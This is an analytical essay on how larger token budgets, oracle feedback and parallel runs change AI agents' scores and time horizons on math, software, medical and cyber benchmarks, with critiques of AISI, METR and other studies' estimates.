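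Each model was run five times on every task without feedback and five times with oracle feedback, except on the cybersecurity tasks, where all runs used oracle feedback. In the runs without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Oracle feedback showed whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

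McFadyen and colleagues scored each run at every point by the best submission the agent had made so far. The resulting curve can never fall, even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

To see how much typical token budgets understate scores, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at those budgets with scores at their own caps. The table shows the gains in points, averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

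| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

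The gain column shows only a slightly larger gain for TerminalBench than for HealthBench, but TerminalBench's cap was just 1.4 times the usual budget, compared with 625 times for HealthBench. TerminalBench's gain per doubling was close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench is the only clearly flat case, since nine doublings of the budget made almost no difference.

Converting these gains into elasticities requires β, the slope that relates success to task length, which McFadyen and colleagues did not estimate. If β were 0.6, as on METR's software tasks, the elasticity would be about 0.24 on FrontierMath, 0.2 on TerminalBench and 0.02 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are rough, but all are far below 1.

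A month later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a seemingly very different result for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The results differ mainly because the gains were measured from different starting budgets. TerminalBench normally limits agents to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, depending on the task, which McFadyen and colleagues estimated to be equivalent to 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. They measured the gain from the top of that range. The median limit is only 15 minutes, so most public runs on TerminalBench probably stop much closer to 1 million tokens and miss a gain of more than 1.3 points.

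The 25% is also almost certainly a relative increase, not a gain of 25 percentage points. AISI also reports a gain of about 22% for maths and academic tasks, yet HLE scores rose only 11.9 points over a much wider range of budgets. Average scores on both software benchmarks ended at around 66%, so a relative gain of 25% would mean they rose from about 53%, or four points per doubling of the budget. Returns on these benchmarks therefore seem moderate between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but above 16 million they nearly disappear on SWE-Bench Pro.

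### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as still rising if it gained at least 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens before the cap, a low bar equivalent to one point per tenfold increase.

All six models passed it on TerminalBench, as did all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones. The two exceptions on The Last Ones were the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get further, and the strongest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. More broadly, the study found that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. On HLE without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every model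 had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

The cybersecurity curves are the most regular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens on The Last Ones and a second simulated attack, with no plateau. In the earlier work, AISI warned that METR's results suggested such steady gains might not extend to all software engineering, and the SWE-Bench Pro results support that warning.

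Many of the curves levelled off because the agents stopped looking for new answers, rather than because they searched for longer and found nothing. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, HLE and HealthBench ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, and few came near the token cap. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a substantial share of runs, 34%, ran out of tokens.

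Experiments on simple questions have the same problem. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested four model families on multiple-choice questions. Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.5 to 2.1 points. But at a medium setting the models used only 7–20% of the tokens they were allowed, so the limit hardly restricted them.

### Repeated answers and feedback

Letting agents submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows how many points agents gained between their first submission and their best, with and without oracle feedback. Its last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that share the same token budget.

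| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback made far more difference on HLE than on the other benchmarks. Without feedback, an agent that has settled on an answer soon repeats itself and the run ends. If it is told the answer is wrong, it can rule that answer out and try another. Agents on HLE needed 12 or 13 submissions to make 90% of their total gain, compared with three or four on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

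When McFadyen and colleagues compared runs on the same tasks, feedback significantly raised the chance of eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, it mainly reduced the number of submissions agents needed. Agents made 90% of their gain within five submissions with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it.

Scoring each run by its best submission overstates the gains an agent would make in practice without feedback, and so understates the value of feedback. If an agent gives twelve different answers to an exam question and the seventh is right, the run counts as a success, even though neither the agent nor its user knows which answer to keep. With oracle feedback this problem doesn't arise, because the run stops at the correct answer.

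McFadyen and colleagues checked the size of this effect by scoring only the first or last submission in runs without feedback. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that another AI model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

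### One long run or several short ones

At the full budget, ten shorter runs did better on average than one long run on all five benchmarks. The advantage was large on HLE and HealthBench and small on the others. It also appeared at much smaller budgets on the benchmarks without tools. It took about 23,000 tokens in total on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but 5 million or more on TerminalBench, 9 million on FrontierMath and 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that has to explore a codebase needs a lot of tokens before it has any chance of success, so splitting a small budget ten ways leaves every run too short. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

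This comparison equalises the tokens agents were allowed to use, but the number they actually used may differ. A single run that ends after three identical answers leaves most of its budget unused, while ten new runs can use ten times as many tokens. Part of the advantage of parallel runs, especially on HLE, may therefore come from more computation.

On HealthBench, the grader probably also inflates the result. McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models. Its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and were about as often too high as too low. Taking the best of several scores favours those that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues argued that the errors cancel out over many submissions, but that applies to averages. In this comparison, a run needs 0.38 to count as a success. If a reply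 deserves 0.2 and the errors are normally distributed, the grader would pass that reply 23% of the time, and at least one of ten equally poor replies 92% of the time. The true effect is smaller, because errors tended to cluster on the same questions.

On HLE, the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 12% of correct ones, so its mistakes would lower the scores if anything. But the figure for ten runs still depends on the assumption that someone can recognise the right answer when it appears.

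Agents often can't tell which of their attempts is correct. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on 496 tasks in web search, coding, reasoning and tool use. More parallel runs made it more likely that at least one was correct, but agents that had to choose a single answer lost much of the benefit. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an AI verifier scored 36 sets of five TerminalBench runs, where each set contained both successes and failures. It gave the runs very similar scores, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 in 14 sets.

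A majority vote does not always solve this problem. In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of voting levelled off or fluctuated in several settings as the number of samples grew. A method that checked the individual claims behind each answer for errors improved more steadily when given the same token budgets. It added little where the model's most common answer was already reliable.

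### When longer reasoning stops helping

AISI's curves cannot fall, so they cannot show whether extra compute hurts performance. Li and colleagues scored the final answer instead, and some of their curves did fall. Whenever an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep working until it had filled a set amount of context. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and a few were erratic from the start. Individual tasks switched between solved and unsolved as the budget rose. Some of this switching was chance, because each budget used a fresh run, but agents also lost correct answers as their record of earlier work grew longer. Forcing an agent to continue after it tries to stop is a harsher test than giving it a large budget and letting it stop early.

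Zhou, Ling and colleagues studied reasoning without tools in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026). They gave two open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition. If a model tried to stop early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. R1-32B's accuracy was 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 54.9% at 16,000, so successive doublings added 8.7, 7.3 and 1.1 points.

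The evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence that extra tokens reduce accuracy. R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and later fell by 0.9 points, which is about half of one problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues support their claim of "overthinking" by counting changes of answer, but the counts do not match the accuracy figures. From 12,000 tokens onward, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 problems, more than the model had solved. Their examples are more convincing. In one, the model correctly arrived at 220, went on to check the boundary cases, and changed its answer to 198.

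They also found that when the model chose the length of its answers, 44.7% of those above 12,000 tokens were correct, compared with 71.9% of those below 4,000. This could simply be because harder problems need longer answers. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of −0.58 between tokens and accuracy on logic puzzles and attributed it mainly to harder puzzles producing longer answers.

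Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, provide better evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. They wrote simple questions with distracting details. In one type, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, models tried to solve the paradox.

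Gema and colleagues asked models to reason for more or fewer tokens. They also collected five answers to each question without specifying a length and ranked them from shortest to longest. This ranking compares answers to the same question, so question difficulty cannot explain the result. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but this drop did not appear when the researchers set the length. On logic puzzles, too, the decline was more consistent when models chose their own length. A model may write more because it is already confused, so longer reasoning probably does not cause all of the decline.

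These questions were designed to expose a weakness, and the effect is far from universal. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on a version with fragments of program code as distractors. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), six newer models lost accuracy when the token limit was lowered from 256,000 towards 1,000. So the tokens that these models use without being forced to generally improve accuracy, though that doesn't mean that forcing them to use more would help.

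Extra reasoning helps a great deal on some tasks done without tools. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, asked models to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order in a list of about 26,000 random words. GPT-5.4 succeeded 62% of the time with up to 16,000 output tokens and 92% with up to 128,000, an average gain of ten percentage points per doubling. But when the list contained 60,000 shorter words, it succeeded only 10% of the time even at the larger limit, so a large budget can still be far too small if the search space is large enough.

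### Does checking explain the differences?

AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Theory would predict this, because checking stops an early error from ruining everything that follows. The cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench fit the pattern, as does HealthBench, where feedback is weak or absent and more compute helps little.

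Two benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Agents had no tools on HLE, yet raising the budget beyond the usual level added 8.3 points even without feedback. Some of that gain comes from scoring each agent on its best submission, which gives credit for lucky guesses the agent could not have identified as correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents could run the code, but nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. The final score depends on the benchmark's tests, and an agent's own tests may miss what those tests check. This would explain why oracle feedback improved success there, since it gave agents information they had not got from running the code.

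Comparisons between benchmarks are weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in many ways besides how easily an agent can check its work. The feedback experiment is stronger evidence because it keeps the tasks and models the same. On HLE, oracle feedback nearly doubled the gain beyond the usual budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where agents can already test much of their work, it had no significant effect on eventual success. Both results support AISI's explanation.

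Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, tested the idea more directly on 15 hard programming tasks, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They compared different ways of using the same number of tokens. The gains from longer reasoning levelled off. The gains from drawing many independent samples also levelled off, at 13 of the 15 tasks (86.7%), even with a perfect checker picking the best sample. When the model could run the tests, see which one failed and revise its program, it eventually solved all 15. Typically, a failing program worked except at some boundary value, which the failed test revealed at once. However, the difference is only two tasks, and the model could run the same tests that decided its score, which few real projects allow.

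Li and Shi also varied the kind of feedback, which helped only when it could detect the relevant fault. A tool that examined the code without running it did not help, because it couldn't detect faulty behaviour. For slide layouts, feedback from a model that looked at screenshots made the results worse, while feedback from software that measured the position of each element helped to repair the layouts.

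Even good feedback does not guarantee good returns. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents lay out analogue circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.478 with 34.5 million. Both could test their designs, but Astra used the results to improve them much more efficiently.

On HealthBench, the curve stayed flat even when oracle feedback told agents their score after every submission, so a lack of checks may not be the whole explanation. A total score is a poor guide to revision because it does not show which of the doctors' criteria a reply missed. But the models may also lack the medical knowledge that the criteria require, which more reasoning would not supply and which they could not look up without tools. Grading errors could also have hidden small improvements. McFadyen and colleagues could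 not tell these explanations apart.

All of these results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, and a better one might turn a flat curve into a rising one. Their rule for stopping repetitive runs was also stricter on FrontierMath, where three similar submissions could end a run even if the agent had done more calculations in between. On the other benchmarks, running any code reset the count.

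A further weakness of FrontierMath as the main example of strong returns in mathematics is that the study used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half more problems solved. The gain varied by ±11.0 points, and newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. Scores probably do rise beyond 1 million tokens, but 12 problems are too few to show how steeply.

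## Time horizon measured at different token budgets

An evaluator who knows how long each task takes a person can measure the time horizon directly at several budgets, instead of inferring it from success rates. AISI has human times for its capture-the-flag tasks, and in July 2026 it published 80% time horizons on them at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. Between the smaller and larger budgets, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

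The budget grew 20-fold in both cases, so the elasticities are

log 6 / log 20 = 0.60 for the single model
log 7 / log 20 = 0.65 for the frontier

At these rates, doubling the horizon takes about three times the tokens. This return is less than linear but much higher than on FrontierMath and the software benchmarks, where the rough elasticities are 0.24 or less.

The frontier figures combine two effects that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, separated, which are larger tasks and more tokens for the same human work. The smaller budget allows 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work at its 2-hour horizon, and the larger one allows about 3.6 million at its 14-hour horizon. The budget therefore grew by a factor of 7 from longer tasks, multiplied by a factor of 2.9 from more tokens per hour of work.

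### How firm the cyber estimates are

For the human times in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. At that time, AISI measured horizons only at 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at that budget.

To compare budgets, AISI "censored" the success rates by tokens, counting a run as a success at a given budget only if the agent solved the task within that many tokens. It then fitted a logistic curve with a penalty that keeps the curve from taking an extreme shape when a model succeeds at almost every task.

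The penalty probably matters a lot for frontier models. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI wrote that success rates without the cap were so high that time horizons became "impossible to calculate". Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour horizon extrapolates beyond the suite's longest task, and its value depends partly on the penalty.

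The 2-hour figure is also hard to interpret, since Mythos Preview could solve tasks of 8 to 12 hours at the same budget. Perhaps those six tasks are unusually easy for AI, or the frontier figure comes from a trend line that runs below the best model. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because if "roughly 2 hours" covers anything from 1.5 to 2.5 hours, the elasticity could be from 0.57 to 0.75. The single model's rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence, because both horizons lie well inside the range of tasks.

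Cutting off long runs may also give a different result from running the agent separately at each budget. METR (2026) notes that the two methods agree only if an agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. Someone with a week to finish a job may start it differently from someone with a day, and an agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might go straight for the most obvious weakness instead of exploring. AISI's method would then understate the horizon at the small budget and overstate the elasticity. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

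Runs can also use less than their full budget, which biases the estimate in the other direction. AISI and Irregular reported an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60 in their earlier cyber experiment, which had a 50-million-token cap. This suggests many runs stopped well short of the cap. If average spending rose only 8-fold when the cap rose 20-fold, the elasticity of the frontier horizon with respect to spending would be 0.94.

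Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a similar measurement using 291 tasks and ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million. The implied elasticity is 0.76.

That figure is probably too high. According to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the larger budget applied only to reruns of tasks that the model had failed, so the model got a second attempt as well as more tokens, and kept every success from the first round. If the model, like GPT-5, has even odds on only a third of the tasks near its horizon, a second attempt raises its success rate there from 50% to 58% even with the same budget. If β is 0.6, this alone lengthens the horizon by a factor of about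 1.5, leaving an elasticity of about 0.5.

Earlier agents gained much less from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used runs with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens to simulate a range of budgets on two sets of cyber tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. One model's success rate on Cybench stayed almost flat as the budget grew, even though it ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures. It was probably using its tokens on approaches that would never have worked.

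### The fewest tokens that solved each task

An elasticity below 1 could mean that long tasks require disproportionately more computation, or that agents waste more computation on them. AISI looked for a minimum requirement by plotting the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task against the time a person needs. It included 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber runs from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

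AISI concluded that the compute an agent needs for a task rises "in proportion" to the time a human needs. Because the pattern holds even for the successes that used the least compute, AISI argued that the task itself requires a minimum amount. This would explain why scores rise smoothly with the budget, since each increase brings slightly longer tasks within reach. It also means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

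In a footnote, AISI describes the relationship between task length and token use as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7–1.0. It gives examples in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These examples do not fit that exponent, because tokens increase about a thousandfold at each step while time increases only 60-fold from a minute to an hour and 40-fold from an hour to a working week. To match the examples, tokens would have to grow as time to the power of about 1.7 to 1.9.

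AISI does not state which variable it regressed on which, and says the underlying work is forthcoming. The table shows what each possible reading implies if a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens. The last column gives the elasticity of the horizon for an agent that never makes a fatal mistake and is limited only by its token budget.

| Relationship | Tokens for one hour | Tokens for a 40-hour week | Elasticity |
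| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens grow as time^0.7 | 88,000 | 1.2 million | 1.4 |
| Tokens grow as time^1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million | 1.0 |
| Time grows as tokens^0.7 | 1.7 million | 340 million | 0.7 |
| AISI's examples | millions | billions | 0.5–0.6 |

The exponent is closer to the examples if it describes how time grows with tokens. But some of AISI's own results contradict the examples. Mythos Preview solved tasks of 8 to 12 hours with at most 2.5 million tokens, the amount given in the examples for one hour of work. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, those successes imply that tokens grow with time raised to a power of at most about 1.

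Another result suggests that the number of tokens needed grows faster with task length. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. It therefore needed at least 12 times as many tokens as tasks about half its length. Results evidently vary widely between tasks, as AISI acknowledges.

When the scatter is wide, the result also depends on which variable is regressed on which. Ordinary regression treats all the scatter as error in the variable it predicts, which flattens the slope whichever variable that is. Suppose the logarithms of tokens and human time have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8. Regressing tokens on time gives an exponent of 0.8, which implies that longer tasks take fewer tokens per hour of human work. Regressing time on tokens also gives 0.8, but this implies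 that longer tasks take more tokens per hour. An exponent slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence for either conclusion.

Token use might grow faster than time partly because agents reread their own work. McFadyen and colleagues count every token a model reads or writes, and an agent typically rereads its whole context at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, 10 steps use 55,000 tokens and 100 steps use about 5 million. Growth becomes roughly linear once summaries stop the context from getting longer. Rereading could therefore explain much of a thousandfold increase in tokens between a minute and an hour, but not another thousandfold increase between an hour and a week.

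### What the cheapest success leaves out

The minimum number of tokens in a successful attempt is a poor estimate of the average number needed per success, because it excludes failed attempts. In the earlier half-life example, an eight-hour task took an average of 2,048 hours of work, but the shortest successful attempt took only eight. Plotting the length of such attempts against task length would give a straight line through the origin, even though the expected amount of work grows exponentially.

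Short tasks also have an advantage because more agents solve them. Suppose token use in successful runs at a task typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest token count among 50 successes would then be about a fifth of the median. If agents have solved a long task only once, the token count of that run will tend to lie near the median. Between one-minute and eight-hour tasks, this difference would raise the apparent exponent by about 0.25, enough to make a true exponent of 0.75 appear to be 1.

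Missing tasks bias the slope the other way. A task appears in the plot only if some agent solved it within the token budget, so the longest tasks shown are ones that AI can solve with relatively few tokens. A ten-hour task that needs 200 million tokens will not appear if every run stops at 50 million. It is hard to say which bias is larger without knowing the number of successes and the budget behind each point.

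The points also come from different agents. The point for a short task may come from one model and the point for a long task from a more capable one, in which case no single agent achieved all the token counts shown. AISI notes that the floor may move as models improve or in domains where agents can compress the work more easily, and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

Irregular proposed a measure that does include failures. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult cyber tasks, AISI and Irregular found that it falls at first as the budget increases, because very short runs rarely succeed. It later rises, because much of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or is working on something it cannot solve.

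The budget that uses the fewest tokens per success may be much smaller than the one with the highest success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and 167 million at the larger one. Repeated short runs would then be the better choice if each attempt at a task had an independent 5% chance of success, but they would be useless for a task that no agent can finish in 2 million tokens.

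### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models could benefit more from large budgets for several reasons. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one generation to the next into three measures. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model uses to solve them.

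They estimated how each measure changed with model generation, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the statistically significant changes on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture the flag | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| TerminalBench | Higher | Higher | Fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Slightly higher | Higher | Slightly fewer |
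| FrontierMath | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| HLE | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| HealthBench | Higher | No clear change | Fewer |

Reach improved most on FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks. On these two and TerminalBench, the gains came mostly on harder tasks. Reliability also improved more on harder tasks in FrontierMath and capture the flag.

These changes affect the curve of horizon against compute differently. If a new model needs half as many tokens for every task but can solve nothing new, its curve keeps the same shape and shifts to lower budgets. It levels off at a smaller budget, so it gains less than its predecessor did when the budget rises from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If a model can solve harder tasks that take more tokens, its curve keeps rising after an older model's has levelled off. A model's 80% horizon also lengthens if it more reliably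 solves tasks that the older model solved only sometimes.

Efficiency alone would therefore narrow the gap between results at small and large budgets. AISI found that the gap was widening on cyber tasks, even though efficiency had also improved there, so greater reach and reliability must have outweighed the gains in efficiency. METR similarly notes that new models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have achieved at any cost.

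Comparing tokens per solved task can understate the gain in efficiency, because the newer model also solves harder tasks, which take more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only tasks that every model had solved. On four of the benchmarks, the changes between generations were similar to those in the first analysis, so the harder tasks do not explain why the gains were uneven.

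The distinction between reach and reliability is less clear. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding in two or more of five runs, so the task would usually count as out of its reach. At a success rate of 50%, the chance is 81%. Some tasks that newer models "unlocked" may therefore be ones older models could already solve occasionally. The difference matters to an operator who can check many attempts, because extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes solve the task.

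Although newer models do better on average, they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, according to AISI. A model with a longer time horizon therefore cannot always replace an older one, even on tasks shorter than that horizon.

### A steeper trend at the larger budget

Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the estimated pace of progress depends on the token budget. For models released in the year before AISI's July analysis, the trend in frontier cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months.

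These trends also imply that the elasticity has been rising. With illustrative doubling times of 4.7 and 2.9 months, the ratio between the horizons at the two budgets grows by a factor of about 2.9 each year. If the ratio is 7 now, it was about 2.4 a year earlier, for an elasticity of 0.3. After another year at the same pace, the ratio would be 20 and the elasticity would be 1.

If the tokens required really do increase in proportion to task length, the elasticity could hardly go much higher, because even an agent that never failed could do tasks only 20 times as long with 20 times the budget. The trend at 50 million tokens would then have to slow down, or the trend at 2.5 million would have to speed up, which could happen if models became more efficient.

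Both trends rest on few models, and the newest ones have the least certain horizons. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model was left out, but it predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above the trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster pace. The slope must be even harder to estimate at 50 million tokens, where the longest tasks in the suite are no longer hard for the best models.

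### Compute beyond what training used

The amount of compute that newer models used on each task during training may explain why they saturate later. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) notes that models learn to reason at length by practising on tasks, using at most a certain amount of compute on each one. For some models, extra compute stops helping at about that amount. Others keep improving well beyond it, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

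Without compute extrapolation, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task might improve up to that budget but gain nothing more from a million tokens. Tillman believes that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had roughly this limit, and that developers began to overcome it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some domains.

A few unusually large training tasks should not count, since a model is unlikely to learn much from them. Tillman therefore defines the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. Two numbers then describe how far the model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those predicted by the curve f fitted to performance below N:

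performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

where C is the compute used on a task. If p is 1, the model improves as though N did not exist, and if p is 0, it gains nothing. With performance measured as the logarithm of the time horizon and f a straight line on a log-log plot, a slope of one half means that the average elasticity beyond N is half what it was below. A model with an elasticity of 0.8 would then need about 5.7 times the compute for each doubling of its horizon, instead of 2.4 times.

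Tillman expects higher ceilings in domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Better context management and teams of agents might raise these ceilings further.

The timing fits AISI's cyber results. AISI and Irregular report that until about November 2025, extra budget rarely changed the outcome because many models levelled off quickly. The older models struggled to keep track of the state of a task, recover from failures and plan over long periods. Newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, R1-32B gained only about one percentage point between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, which also fits but does not identify the cause.

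But these results fit a simpler explanation equally well. Developers may have started training models on much longer tasks, which would raise N itself. A model that keeps improving up to 50 million tokens would not be extrapolating if it had often used that many in training. Tillman acknowledges that people outside the companies usually cannot tell, because they do not know how much compute each training task used. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different limits per task and see whether their curves level off at different points.

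The scaffold might also contribute. AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate its effect from the model's, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

The explanations have different consequences for forecasts. If developers have to train on tasks of a given size before extra inference compute helps at that size, they need more training compute each time they raise the saturation point. If models extrapolate to larger tasks than they were trained on, an operator can get longer horizons from an existing model by using more inference compute. What developers observe during training would then be a poor guide to what the model can do at the largest budgets.

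### Trading training compute for inference compute

More training can produce a model that needs fewer tokens for the same result, so training and inference compute are partly interchangeable. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated that it requires between 10 and 100 times as much.

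Ruiloba Portilla grouped public benchmark results by training compute and by inference tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the more heavily trained models reached 70% with 111,300 tokens. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That ratio is 10^1.16, and an exponent of 1.16 is within the earlier range but does not support the stated value of 1.4.

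The ratio also compares tokens rather than computation. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, so it does less computation per token. By a common rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be about 3.2 times smaller. Using 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.6 times as much computation. Real models depart from this rule, and those in the comparison also differ in age and training methods, so the true trade-off between training and inference compute could be quite different.

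A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model's advantage is greater on harder benchmarks, and possibly on those with longer tasks. If so, making up for less training compute takes more inference compute as tasks get longer, and no single exponent describes the trade-off between the two.

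Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that a model without extended reasoning would need about 10 times more training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale on GPQA and two sets of maths problems. But these are short questions, and the figure does not translate directly into a time horizon.

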